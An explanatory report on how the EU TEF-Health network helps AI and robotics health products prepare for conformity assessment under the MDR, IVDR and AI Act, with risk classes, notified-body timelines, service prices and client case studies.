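# TEF-Health and the certification of medical devices under the EU's MDR and IVDR

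## What must a medical AI product pass before it can be sold in the EU, and what is TEF-Health?

TEF-Health is a publicly co-funded European network of hospitals, universities, laboratories and testing organisations that companies use to test artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics for healthcare in realistic conditions before selling them. Most of these products legally count as medical devices. A company may generally sell a medical device in the European Union only after a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the device meets one of two regulations. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers devices in general, including software with a medical purpose. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples taken from the body, such as blood or tissue, and the software that goes with them. TEF-Health's value to a company depends largely on how much its tests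 help with the conformity assessment.

### From intended purpose to CE marking

The procedure starts when the manufacturer states the product's intended purpose, meaning what it does, for which patients, and who uses it. The manufacturer is the company that markets the device under its own name and is legally responsible for its conformity. Under Annex VIII of the MDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the intended purpose determines the risk class. It also determines whether the product is a medical device at all. Under the recitals of the IVDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), software is a device if its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose. The MDR's rule is much the same. General-purpose software is not a device, even when a hospital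 uses it, and neither is software for well-being. A wristband app that shows runners their pulse is not a device, but it becomes one if the company sells it as a way to detect heart-rhythm disorders.

The manufacturer then works out the product's risk class, which determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. For that scrutiny, the manufacturer prepares technical documentation and a quality management system. The technical documentation contains the design, risk, test and clinical evidence. The quality management system is a set of documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring devices, usually based on the international standard ISO 13485. Every manufacturer needs one, including small software companies, and it must be proportionate to the risk class and type of device.

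For most low-risk devices, the manufacturer can do the rest alone. For other devices, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices and issue MDR or IVDR certificates. Each notified body may assess only devices that fall under the device codes in its designation, according to the *FAQ* (2025) from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. A manufacturer therefore has to find one with the right codes before asking for a quotation.

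After signing a contract with the manufacturer, the notified body audits the quality management system, partly on the manufacturer's premises, and examines the technical documentation. For the riskiest devices, it checks every product's file. For most devices in the middle classes, it may check only a representative product from the range. This sampling saves time for a large company with many similar products, but not for a start-up with only one.

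If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and enters it in Eudamed, the EU's database on medical devices. The manufacturer then signs the EU declaration of conformity, a legal document that every device needs whether or not a notified body took part. Finally, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the device to declare that the device meets the EU rules that apply to it. The manufacturer is responsible for the marking, although people sometimes say, incorrectly, that the notified body "awards" it.

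Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer has to collect experience from its use, report serious incidents and correct faults, while the notified body returns for surveillance audits, some of them unannounced. The manufacturer must also submit planned substantial changes to the notified body. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), the notified body has at most 30 days to decide whether a change needs further assessment and at most 90 more to carry out that assessment. For a company that wants to retrain its model every few months, these reviews may matter as much as the first certificate.

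### Risk classes and the software rule

The MDR and the IVDR each have four device classes. The table below shows the current classes as described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise both laws. The last column follows Team-NB's list of devices that need a notified body.

| Law | Class | Risk | Notified body? |
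|---|---|---|---|
| MDR | I | Low | Only in special cases, such as sterile or measuring devices |
| MDR | IIa | Low to medium | Yes |
| MDR | IIb | Medium to high | Yes |
| MDR | III | High | Yes |
| IVDR | A | Low for the individual and for public health | Only if sterile |
| IVDR | B | Moderate for the individual, low for public health | Yes |
| IVDR | C | High for the individual, moderate for public health | Yes |
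| IVDR | D | High for both | Yes, and an EU reference laboratory also verifies performance |

The IVDR puts tests for the screening, diagnosis or staging of cancer in class C, so a program that looks for tumour cells in digitised tissue slides would normally be in class C.

Rule 11 in Annex VIII is the main rule for classifying software under the MDR. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I. Under a separate provision, software that drives another device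 takes that device's class.

A hypothetical software product reads chest X-rays and flags those with signs of possible lung cancer so that a radiologist opens them first. The MDR applies, rather than the IVDR, because an X-ray is an image of the body and not a sample from it. The software is in at least class IIa because the flag gives the radiologist information used to make a diagnosis.

Whether it stays there depends on what happens when the software is wrong. Suppose it misses a tumour and puts the image at the bottom of the list. If a radiologist still reads every image the same day, the patient loses a few hours, and the manufacturer has a decent case for class IIa. If the manufacturer instead intends the same algorithm to clear "normal" images that nobody reads afterwards, a missed tumour could go untreated for months, and class IIb or III becomes hard to avoid.

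Read literally, the words "may cause" would put a great deal of software in class III, because almost any diagnostic error can lead to death through some chain of events. The European Commission's guidance on classifying medical software takes a less strict approach, using a framework from an international forum of device regulators. The framework combines the state of the patient (critical, serious or non-serious) with the significance of the information (whether it diagnoses or treats, drives the next clinical step, or only informs). Software that drives the next step is class IIa for a patient in a serious condition and class IIb for one in a critical condition. Only software that diagnoses or treats in critical situations is class III. The manufacturer of the X-ray software would therefore have to argue over whether suspected lung cancer is "serious" or "critical". The guidance is not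 binding, but notified bodies use it, and a manufacturer that departs from it should expect questions.

None of these readings puts the product in class I, and most medical AI falls outside it too. Such products are useful because they give doctors information that bears on diagnosis or treatment, and Rule 11 covers software that does this. Under the older EU directives, many software manufacturers needed no notified body. The transitional rules set a deadline of the end of 2028 for devices in that position. The Johner Institute, a medical software consultancy, warns that Rule 11 could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate. The worry about cost is fair, especially for small firms, but it is hard to argue that a program whose mistakes can delay a cancer diagnosis belongs in the lowest risk class.

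### The AI Act inside the same assessment

A medical AI product will also have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but this does not require a second procedure. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, including the MDR and IVDR, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment. So most medical AI whose risk class requires a notified body must also meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

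The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act and sets the current rules. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the MDR or IVDR procedure, and the assessment includes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The notified body also checks the quality management system that the AI Act requires, which the manufacturer may integrate into its existing system for devices.

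These requirements will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act originally provided. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and will probably lead to disputes over how much retraining counts as a significant change.

Notified bodies have an earlier deadline. Those that already work under the MDR or IVDR may assess the AI requirements under their existing designation if the authorities have checked their independence and competence for it, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out, and the rest were still in development. The Commission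 also has until August 2027 to specify where laws such as the MDR already protect patients well enough that parts of the AI Act need not apply. A manufacturer planning a 2029 launch therefore cannot yet know exactly how its notified body will check the AI requirements.

### Few notified bodies, long waits

In December 2025 the European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. Not all of these companies need a certificate in any given year, but notified bodies must divide their time between new products and older devices that manufacturers have to move to the new laws before transitional periods expire between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029.

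Team-NB said in March 2025 that a conformity assessment typically takes 9 to 24 months, and longer in some cases. A company relying on its first round of investment might survive a nine-month assessment but not a two-year one.

A Commission regulation of May 2026 has since limited how long a notified body can take. It allows 30 days to review the application and sign the contract, 120 days for the quality management audit, 90 days for the technical documentation review and 20 days for the decision and certificate. In the most common procedure, the audit and the documentation review run in parallel, so the limits add up to 170 days. According to QbD Group, a consultancy, they apply from 25 February 2027.

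An assessment can take longer than 170 days because the notified body can stop the clock while the manufacturer answers questions or fixes shortcomings, up to four times in the audit and four times in the documentation review. The clock also stops while the notified body waits for an expert panel or a reference laboratory. The limits therefore restrain slow notified bodies much more than they help manufacturers with incomplete files. The Commission's evaluation of the two laws found that incomplete clinical evidence prolongs assessments, so for now manufacturers can most reliably save time by submitting a file that raises few questions. The pending revision aims at shorter and more predictable procedures, but it was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament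 would vote on it in December.

### TEF-Health

Much of TEF-Health's purpose is to help companies build such a file. A TEF, or Testing and Experimentation Facility, is an EU co-funded site or network where companies test AI products in realistic conditions. There are four, for health, farming, manufacturing and cities. TEF-Health started in January 2023 and is funded until December 2027. Its budget is about €60 million, half from the European Commission and half from member states and participating organisations, according to the *TEF-Health* page of the University of Žilina, one of the Slovak partners. The Charité university hospital in Berlin coordinates the project under Professor Petra Ritter, who heads its brain simulation section. As of late 2026, TEF-Health's *About* page listed 52 partners at 32 sites in 10 countries, organised into nine groups called nodes. The undated Žilina page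 lists nine countries: Germany, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden.

The European Commission says the facilities are for products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a scale that runs from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in everyday use. At level 6 a prototype works in a relevant setting, and at level 8 the system is complete and qualified. The X-ray software would therefore already be able to read images, perhaps from one hospital, but would still need to be tested on other scanners and patients. TEF-Health accepts companies of any size and research organisations. Small and medium-sized firms get reduced prices under the EU's state-aid rules, and larger ones pay the market rate.

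## Why does TEF-Health not certify products itself?

TEF-Health does not certify products because EU law leaves MDR and IVDR certificates to notified bodies, and TEF-Health is not a notified body. Instead, it helps manufacturers prepare for the conformity assessment. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a set of answers that the project copied from the European Commission, says that TEFs "should not be seen as replacing certification bodies". The Commission expects the health TEF to know how medical device certification works, so that the tests it offers are relevant to certification, and to have contacts with the relevant public bodies "without replacing them".

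The Commission wrote these answers in 2021 and 2022, before TEF-Health started, for organisations thinking of applying for the funding. They show what the Commission wanted from a TEF, but they could not have given one the power to certify medical devices, because the MDR and IVDR determine who has that power.

### Who can issue a certificate

A notified body's designation covers the whole assessment. Annex VII of the MDR requires it to have documented procedures for every step, from the contacts before an application to the decision and the surveillance afterwards. A TEF-Health job is much smaller and, as TEF-Health describes it, runs from a request through a contract to delivery. When the job closes, the company and the partner that did the work each fill in an evaluation form, and the paperwork includes a statement of the state aid involved. No one from TEF-Health has a legal duty to audit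 the manufacturer afterwards.

A consortium could not be designated as a notified body anyway. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member-state representatives, advises on both regulations. Under its guidance, *MDCG 2019-6-Rev.5*, an organisation that assesses conformity must be a registered legal entity, although a single department of it may do the assessing, so a testing company with a medical devices division can qualify. TEF-Health is a group of separate organisations working under one grant. It would first have to set up a legal entity, which would then have to go through designation itself. Even TEF-Health's customers sign contracts with the hospital, university or laboratory that does the work, not with the consortium.

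Some partners have links to notified bodies, but TEF-Health itself still does not certify products. If a partner were a notified body, that partner would issue any certificate under its own designation and after its own procedure. Independence rules would also limit how much it could help a manufacturer whose file it was going to assess.

The manufacturer stays responsible no matter who ran the tests. Gobert, Rappe, Van Gyseghem and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the University of Namur in Belgium, examined the legal position for the consortium in *Legal, Ethical Framework* (deliverable D2.1). They identified the manufacturers as the companies that use TEF-Health. They noted that under the MDR only the manufacturer has the duty to carry out a clinical evaluation, the continuing assessment of clinical data on a device. A hospital can run a study for the manufacturer, but it cannot take over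 that duty. According to the European Union's official guidance, *CE marking*, the manufacturer is responsible for the entire product, including components and systems that other companies supplied.

A TEF-Health report is evidence for the notified body to weigh. If a partner hospital tests the X-ray software on images from three scanners and reports how many tumours the software missed, the manufacturer puts that report into its technical documentation. The notified body may accept the result, ask whether the hospital tested the version that the manufacturer now wants to sell, or find that the patients differed too much from those in the intended purpose. It cannot simply adopt the hospital's conclusion, because it has to defend its own decision. Gobert and colleagues explained that national authorities re-examine a number of each notified body's reviews, particularly those of clinical documents.

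A bad result does not bind the notified body either. But the manufacturer cannot omit it, because the MDR requires a clinical evaluation to consider unfavourable data.

### Conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies

In the Namur report, Gobert and colleagues wrote that TEF-Health "or some particular partners" might count as conformity assessment bodies under the AI Act, but that role would not necessarily include certification. The proposal for the Act, which they were analysing, used the term for any body that carries out third-party conformity assessment activities, "including testing, certification and inspection". The MDR has almost the same definition and adds calibration. A laboratory could therefore fall under the term because it tests products for conformity, without ever issuing a certificate.

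A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated under the law in question. Gobert and colleagues drew this distinction in discussing the MDR. They wrote, loosely, that only notified bodies can award the CE marking, but this is true of the certificate behind it. A laboratory that is only a conformity assessment body cannot issue that certificate, however good its tests are.

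The passage on the AI Act is less careful. It lists conditions for conformity assessment bodies, such as independence from the provider, competent staff and documented processes, and adds that these bodies must apply to a national authority for notification. The proposal set these conditions for notified bodies. A partner must meet all of them to issue certificates, but it does not need a notification just to run tests for a manufacturer. The lawyers raised a possibility in a single sentence, without naming a partner or working out what would follow, so the passage is weak evidence that TEF-Health has, or expects, a certifying role.

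Becoming a notified body would also take time. Even existing notified bodies for medical devices have to apply for designation under the AI Act, and Team-NB complained in 2026 that almost two years available for setting up the national procedures had gone largely unused. A TEF-Health partner with no designation would have more to do than these bodies.

The Namur report also leaves out the IVDR, partly because it does not consider in vitro tests central to the project. The gap matters little for certification, since the guidance on legal entities covers both regulations and the IVDR has its own notified bodies. A maker of software for tissue slides would still get less help from the report than the maker of the X-ray software.

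### What the AI Act says about TEFs

The AI Act gives TEFs a role in two of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose but do not create powers or duties of their own. Under Recital 145, TEFs should help put the Act into practice and can give "technical and scientific support to providers and notified bodies". In the Act, a provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, which for a medical device is normally the manufacturer.

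The support can therefore go to either the manufacturer or the notified body. A manufacturer might ask a TEF to measure how its software performs on images from an unfamiliar scanner. A notified body might ask for advice on how to check such a measurement. In both cases, the TEF does not decide whether the product passes.

Under *Recital 147*, the Commission should, as far as possible, make it easier for bodies with official tasks in conformity assessment to use TEFs. These bodies include the expert panels, expert laboratories and reference laboratories that work under the MDR and IVDR. They could draw on a TEF's equipment and expertise but would remain responsible for their official tasks.

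The recitals were renumbered after the proposal, so readers can easily look up the wrong passages. The Namur report cites recitals 74 and 75, the numbers used in the proposal. The University of Žilina quotes the same text as "Article 74" and "Article 75" of the Act. This is a more serious mistake, because recitals, unlike articles, are not binding law, and Article 74 of the adopted Act is about market surveillance.

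The wording on TEFs became slightly firmer, from "should possibly contribute" in the proposal to "should contribute" in the adopted text, which also singles out small companies and start-ups among those that need help. The wording has not changed since, according to a page on *Recital 145* from the website euaiact.com, checked against the official consolidated text. Neither version mentions certification by TEFs.

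### Looser wording in the project's own texts

TEF-Health does not approve medical devices, but the press release for the launch of the four TEFs, *Europe launches massive AI test facilities* (2023), could suggest otherwise because it describes them as a filter that provides "testing and approval as a service". The release also compares TEFs to Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. This comparison is much more accurate, because a good Euro NCAP rating may help to sell a car, but the car still needs separate legal approval before it can go on the road.

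The project's founding documents are ambiguous rather than wrong about certification. Gobert and colleagues, citing the grant agreement, describe TEF-Health as a facility for "rapid validation and certification". An organisation can speed up certification without certifying anything itself, for instance by helping a company submit a better file, and this is the natural reading given the Commission's answers. But the grant agreement also lists "assessing conformity" among the activities of each node, which could mean either checking a product against requirements or carrying out the legal procedure.

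No testing service can ensure that its customers' products end up complying with the law. The manufacturer may change the product after the test, or the notified body may disagree about what the test proved. The lawyers therefore went too far in wanting TEF-Health to design its services to ensure compliance.

Three years later, the wording was still loose. In *Unlocking Health*, a TEF-Health brochure for companies published in May 2026, the Belgian partners present the network as a "one-stop" access point for "testing, validation, conformity assessment and real-world experimentation". A section on regulatory and legal support mentions conformity assessment again, in relation to the MDR, the AI Act and various standards. The services listed there are more modest, including regulatory support for clinical research, an evaluation of software quality and a roadmap for technical conformity assessment,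 which can show a company the steps it has to take but does not carry them out.

The brochure is also inconsistent about who belongs to the network. Its introduction mentions the expertise of "notified bodies", while a later page lists "associations of notified bodies" among the partners. An association of notified bodies does not issue certificates, so the difference matters to a company that hopes to get testing and a certificate in one place.

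This wording would probably not mislead an experienced manufacturer, which already knows that it needs a notified body. The risk is greater for start-ups that have never certified a device, and they are among TEF-Health's main customers. A start-up that budgets for a TEF-Health "conformity assessment" and later discovers that it still needs one from a notified body may have lost months. The European Commission now words this more carefully, writing on its page about the TEFs, updated in September 2026, that TEF-Health "supports" clinical validation, safety assessment and regulatory compliance.

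### What a voluntary certificate proves

LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, coordinates the French partners in TEF-Health, and its wording is the hardest to reconcile with the position that TEF-Health does not certify products. Its list of subsidised TEF services includes the certification of AI processes, AI functionalities and management systems, and LNE adds that TEF services "can also lead to CE marking". However, the list also covers the TEFs for farming and cities, and LNE does not sort it by sector, so some items may not be meant for medical devices.

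These certificates are voluntary unless a notified body issues them under the MDR or IVDR. A voluntary certificate shows that the issuer found that something met stated criteria. Its value depends on the criteria, the issuer's competence and what the issuer examined. A certificate for an AI process might show that a company tests each new version of its model systematically, but it would give a notified body little evidence of whether the X-ray software finds tumours. Even if a manufacturer has an ISO 13485 certificate, the notified body still does its own audit.

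EU authorities have warned about voluntary certificates more than once. In 2022, the European Commission addressed a note, *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation*, to the national authorities that supervise products and notified bodies. Voluntary certificates had spread during the COVID-19 pandemic for products including medical devices and protective equipment. Some carried the CE marking, or the number of a notified body that was not designated for the product. Issuers usually checked only documents.

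The European Commission responded with strict limits. Where the law requires a notified body, as it does for most medical AI, the manufacturer may not sign the declaration of conformity or affix the CE marking based only on another body's assessment. Authorities should take products off the market if the manufacturer skipped the required procedure. Where the law requires no third party but a manufacturer brings one in anyway, the resulting document may be called a "certificate" only if the issuer is a notified body for that area. So a TEF-Health partner without a designation should not call its report on a class I app a certificate, even though the app needs no notified body.

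Of the services on LNE's list, the certification of AI functionalities is the most likely to raise this problem, because it concerns what a product does. If the product is a medical device, a customer could easily mistake the certificate for proof that the device meets the MDR. The certification of management systems is more familiar, and the Commission's note is mainly about product certificates.

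The Commission was reacting to paper checks and misused numbers. A hospital that runs software on real patient data is doing far more serious work, and its report may be excellent evidence, but the report has the same legal status as a voluntary certificate. The EU still warns companies, in guidance last checked in July 2026, that voluntary certificates are not valid for CE marking and may mislead customers and regulators.

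A buyer can tell from the product whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because the body's four-digit number must then appear next to the CE marking. Testing at TEF-Health does not add a number. The EU's public NANDO database shows what each notified body may assess.

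## What evidence does TEF-Health help manufacturers prepare?

TEF-Health helps manufacturers prepare test data, measurements of how well a product works, regulatory documents and clinical studies. The results can go into the technical documentation, the clinical evaluation or the quality management system, where a notified body will look for them. The May 2026 TEF-Health brochure groups what companies can buy in Belgium into six categories.

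Four organisations provide the Belgian services. Multitel and CETIC are research centres for digital technology, HUmani is a network of five hospitals, and VITO is a Flemish research organisation. The table gives one example of a service from each category. The Belgian partners do not match their services to parts of the manufacturer's file, so the last column does this based on how the MDR divides up the evidence.

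| Category | Belgian example | Full price | Reduced price | Where the result can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Analysis of a dataset's distribution | €1,000-1,300 a day | €700-1,000 | Technical documentation: data behind the software tests |
| AI model evaluation | Model performance evaluation | €1,000-1,300 a day | €700-1,000 | Technical documentation: software verification and validation |
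| Regulatory and legal support | Evaluation of AI software quality | €1,144 a day | €858 | Technical documentation and quality management system |
| Controlled environments | Electromagnetic tests in a simulated room | €1,400-2,000 a day | €1,100-1,700 | Technical documentation: pre-clinical tests |
| Workflow tests | CETIC's services | €1,144 a day | €858 | Technical documentation: usability and risk management |
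| Clinical evaluation with patients | Biostatistics | €265 an hour | €202 | Clinical evaluation |

### From datasets to patients

HUmani provides structured hospital data for €63 to €83 an hour and can also clean and annotate a company's own data. Multitel analyses how a dataset is distributed, which can show, for instance, that it contains few older women or few images from one make of scanner. A dataset provides evidence about a device only after someone runs the device on it. The manufacturer also has to keep training and test data separate, because software usually does better on images it was trained on.

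Model evaluation happens on a computer, before any physical or clinical trial. For the X-ray software, a partner could count the tumours it misses in images from hospitals that took no part in its development. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden evaluates imaging models through its digital health unit, SMAILE. A typical project takes four to six weeks and ends with an evaluation report, according to the TEF-Health catalogue. The report belongs with the software tests in the technical documentation, and it can also support the clinical evaluation if the images come from real patients with a reliable diagnosis.

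The MDR requires protection against unauthorised access. In Belgium, CETIC looks for security holes in software and tries to break into it, for €1,144 a day. VITO, also in Belgium, helps companies monitor a model after launch, which can contribute to the manufacturer's post-market surveillance plan.

Regulatory support mostly produces documents and corrections, not new measurements. The Instituto Pedro Nunes (IPN), an innovation institute in Coimbra, Portugal, offers the broadest support. It helps with the quality management system, technical documentation, risk management, registration in Eudamed and, where the device's class requires it, the application to a notified body (Instituto Pedro Nunes, 2025). IPN also compiles clinical evaluation reports and looks for gaps in a company's existing clinical data. The client must supply a device description, test reports and a risk report, according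 to the catalogue entry on CE marking in TEF-Health's *Regulatory Consulting*. IPN turns these into technical documentation, but this cannot replace tests the company never ran, such as testing its software on a second scanner.

Engineers test prototypes in a controlled environment without patients, for example on models of body parts, on cadavers or in a motion laboratory. Multitel's electromagnetic tests check whether a device disturbs other equipment. Instituto Pedro Nunes (IPN) has a similar set-up for what its *Testing and Validation* calls "pre-compliance" testing. This lets a manufacturer find a fault cheaply, but the manufacturer normally still needs the full test for its file. The X-ray software needs neither test if it runs on the hospital's own computers.

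Workflow tests take place in a working hospital but do not involve patients. They could show whether radiologists notice the software's flags, or whether the software loses images during transfer from the hospital's archive. The manufacturer can use these results in its usability tests and risk analysis. A finding that the software saves each radiologist ten minutes a day helps more with sales than with the conformity assessment, unless the manufacturer claims that the software saves time.

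Studies with patients, the last category, bear most directly on the clinical evaluation. HUmani offers feasibility studies, data management, study procedures and medical writing, mostly for under €100 an hour. Its biostatisticians cost far more, but a company should probably hire them first, because running a study well doesn't make up for having too few patients.

Some services in the Belgian catalogue do not produce evidence for a medical device. CETIC also offers a digital model of hospital sterilisation facilities and route planning for dispatching software. These may be useful to a hospital supplier, but they would add little to a notified body's review of diagnostic software.

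### What companies pay

Multitel charges €1,000 to €1,300 a day for its "technical conformity assessment roadmap". The brochure gives no typical duration, but ten days, for example, would cost €10,000 to €13,000 at full price and €7,000 to €10,000 at the reduced price. Any tests the roadmap requires cost extra.

To get the reduced price, a company must be small or medium-sized under the EU definition and incorporated in a member state. It must also have received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three fiscal years and be able to pay the rest of the bill. The aid cap applies per country, so a company that has used up its allowance in Belgium may still qualify in Portugal.

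Discounts vary widely between partners. CETIC takes 25% off. VITO's hourly rate falls from €175 to €0-100. IPN's hourly rate for support with CE marking depends on the consultant's seniority and falls from €85-150 to €0-120. A start-up with little money should therefore ask for quotations in several countries before settling on the nearest partner.

### What one test result covers

A test provides evidence only for the intended purpose, product version and patients it covered. Suppose a hospital tests the X-ray software to sort images, all of which radiologists will still read. If the manufacturer later wants the software to clear normal images by itself, the manufacturer needs to know how many cancers the software would miss. The first test may have included too few cancers to estimate that number.

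AI companies often retrain their models, which makes test reports harder to reuse. A report on version 2.1 supports version 2.2 only if the manufacturer can show that the change does not affect the result, and after retraining that usually means running the test again. It helps if the partner keeps the test images and never gives them to the developers. Even then, if a company tests many versions on the same images and keeps the best one, its score will overstate the model's performance.

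Even when software performs equally well, its results can mean different things in different groups of patients. Suppose the software flags 90% of patients with cancer and, wrongly, 10% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer, it flags 260 people, of whom 180 have the disease. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 people have cancer, it flags 108, of whom 9 have the disease. Screening also finds smaller tumours, so the software might not flag 90% of the cancers there. A manufacturer that tests only in the clinic therefore has weak evidence for a product intended for screening.

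### CardioAI

CardioAI is the published case in which a TEF-Health partner worked most directly on a notified body's objections. The software marks up and interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Its maker, XOresearch, had already released it in Ukrainian medical centres, according to TechUkraine's *Ukrainian MedTech device Cardio.AI is already in medical centers*. The company needed to meet the MDR to sell it in the EU.

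A notified body had already found faults by the time IPN was working on the case. TEF-Health's *CardioAI Pilot for ECG Analysis and CE Certification* mentions deficiency reports, in which the notified body lists where a file falls short, and nonconformities that audits had found in the quality management system. IPN reviewed and updated the technical documentation, helped answer the deficiency reports and worked through the nonconformities with corrective actions in line with ISO 13485. It also advised on how to enter the EU market.

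Such help can save time because an assessment pauses while a manufacturer prepares its answers. The time saved in this case is unknown. TEF-Health does not say how many deficiencies there were, what they concerned, how long IPN worked or what the company paid. It also does not describe a new test of how accurately the software reads ECGs, so the evidence IPN helped prepare seems to have been mainly documents and procedures.

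TEF-Health says that the pilot achieved "compliance with MDR requirements" and moved the product from technology readiness level 7 to 8. But among the key outcomes it lists only "preparedness for CE marking", and it says that the work positions the company for certification. The second description is safer, because the notified body decides whether the file complies.

XOresearch may have the certificate by now. In its marketing for the product, the company says it has obtained MDR certification and expects clearance in the United States in 2026. It gives no certificate number, date or notified body there, so the certification remains the company's own claim. A hospital considering the software should ask for the certificate and check that it covers the version on offer.

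CardioAI's story, like the ones that follow, is TEF-Health's own account of a client it helped. None of them compares the client with a similar company that did not use TEF-Health.

### Three other clients

Median Technologies, a French company with about 230 employees at the end of 2022, received the first service that TEF-Health delivered to a small or medium-sized company. Median was developing eyonis, a family of AI products for cancer diagnosis, and wanted to know whether its development process was sound. LNE, the French testing laboratory, first checked the design documents, the risk analysis and the evaluation plan for missing information. It then met the development team in sessions that TEF-Health compares to a certification audit, with questions adapted from LNE's 2021 scheme for certifying AI processes. Finally, LNE wrote a report on the strengths and weaknesses of Median's process.

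This kind of evidence belongs mainly in the quality management system, which must cover how a manufacturer designs and checks its products. TEF-Health's *Consulting the Conception, Development and Evaluation Process of AI Systems* lists LNE's tentative price for such an assessment as €5,000 to €10,000, or €1,500 to €3,500 at the reduced rate. The reduced rate looks like good value for a company that has never been audited. TEF-Health has not published the weaknesses that LNE found or what Median did about them.

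In March 2026, Median Technologies (2026) announced that GMED, a French notified body, had certified the company's quality management system to ISO 13485. In July, Median announced that eyonis LCS, which finds and classifies lung nodules on CT scans, had received CE marking as a class IIb device, also after an assessment by GMED. Median credits neither TEF-Health nor LNE in the July announcement, and three years of other work probably contributed far more to the CE marking than one review of the process.

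The performance figures came from Median, not from LNE's review. Median Technologies (2026) reports that eyonis LCS detected 93.3% of cancers and correctly ruled out cancer in 92.4% of cases without it. The company also advertises 66% fewer missed cancers and 68% fewer false alarms. It estimated these reductions by comparing its results with figures for unaided radiologists (80.3% and 76.4%) from a 2021 review of screening studies. Because the patients and scans were different, the reductions are much weaker evidence than the detection rates. To measure the benefit properly, radiologists would have to read the same scans with and without the software, in the sort of study a TEF-Health hospital could run.

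AllyArm, an Italian start-up, needed clinical evidence for its ALLY-06 exoskeleton, a robotic arm support that attaches to a wheelchair and helps people with severe neuromotor impairments to drink, reach for objects or touch their face. The user controls it with a joystick, an app or spoken commands. The Politecnico di Milano compared it with BRIDGE, an earlier exoskeleton already supported by a clinical investigation and a 2021 journal article, instead of running a new trial. TEF-Health's *Upper limb exoskeleton clinical evaluation* reports that the two devices had similar technical, kinematic and clinical characteristics, and that AllyArm could then use the BRIDGE evidence for its own device.

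The MDR allows this, but only if the two devices are equivalent in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics. Biological equivalence concerns the materials that touch the body, which matter for a device that a patient wears against the skin for hours. TEF-Health does not mention biological equivalence and gives no measurements from the comparison. It says the device "has eventually been certified as class I", so a notified body probably never examined the claim of equivalence. The method still makes sense for a start-up, since it can spare disabled patients a trial that would mostly repeat an earlier one.

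The German start-up Sonovum is developing a device that estimates the pressure inside the skull from outside the head, for patients with severe brain injuries. The device uses AI models to interpret a new kind of signal, the brain's pulse wave. No comparable device existed, so Sonovum could not use evidence from one. The research organisation Fraunhofer gave the company access to its biosignals laboratory, ran controlled physical tests and feasibility studies, and advised on the software and the AI models. According to TEF-Health's *Fraunhofer-Institute for Integrated Circuits IIS and Sonovum GmbH*, the tests "established performance evidence" and took the product from readiness level 6 to level 8.

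For a pressure monitor, the most useful figure would be how far its readings differ from those of a probe inside the skull. TEF-Health publishes neither this figure nor the number of test subjects. It also describes Sonovum as heading for readiness level 10, although the European Commission's scale stops at 9. Sonovum was still running a clinical study when TEF-Health wrote its account, and the clinical evaluation will depend much more on that study than on the laboratory tests. The company's older device had a CE marking under the previous directive. *Sonovum GmbH*, a profile by the German industry association Spectaris, gave 2025 as the new device's expected launch date.

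### In vitro diagnostics

The MDR requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is safe, works as intended and benefits patients. The IVDR instead requires a performance evaluation, which covers scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. For software that looks for tumour cells in tissue slides, the manufacturer establishes scientific validity by showing that the cell features the software measures are associated with the cancer. It establishes analytical performance by showing that the software measures those features correctly and consistently, including on slides that another laboratory stained or scanned. It establishes clinical performance by showing that the results match the patients' actual disease.

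A partner can often test such software on stored samples without recruiting patients, but it needs well-documented slides and people who understand laboratory methods. The two kinds of evaluation are similar for software, because EU guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation under the MDR into nearly the same three parts as the IVDR does. Instituto Pedro Nunes notes in *IPN HealthProof* that ISO 13485 suits both laws, so a manufacturer can use the same quality management system for both.

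TEF-Health initially paid little attention to in vitro diagnostics. Gobert and colleagues left the IVDR out of their 2023 legal report partly because diagnostics were "not at the core" of the project, though they listed it among the laws that might need analysis later.

Companies can now buy help specifically for diagnostics. IPN's support with CE marking covers both the MDR and the IVDR. Another entry in TEF-Health's *Regulatory Consulting* lists a separate service for performance evaluation under the IVDR, at the same hourly rates. The Slovak partners analyse DNA and RNA, and the Swedish partners specialise in combining several kinds of molecular data on cancer. Both groups could produce measurements for the analytical part of an evaluation, though the brochure does not link either to the IVDR.

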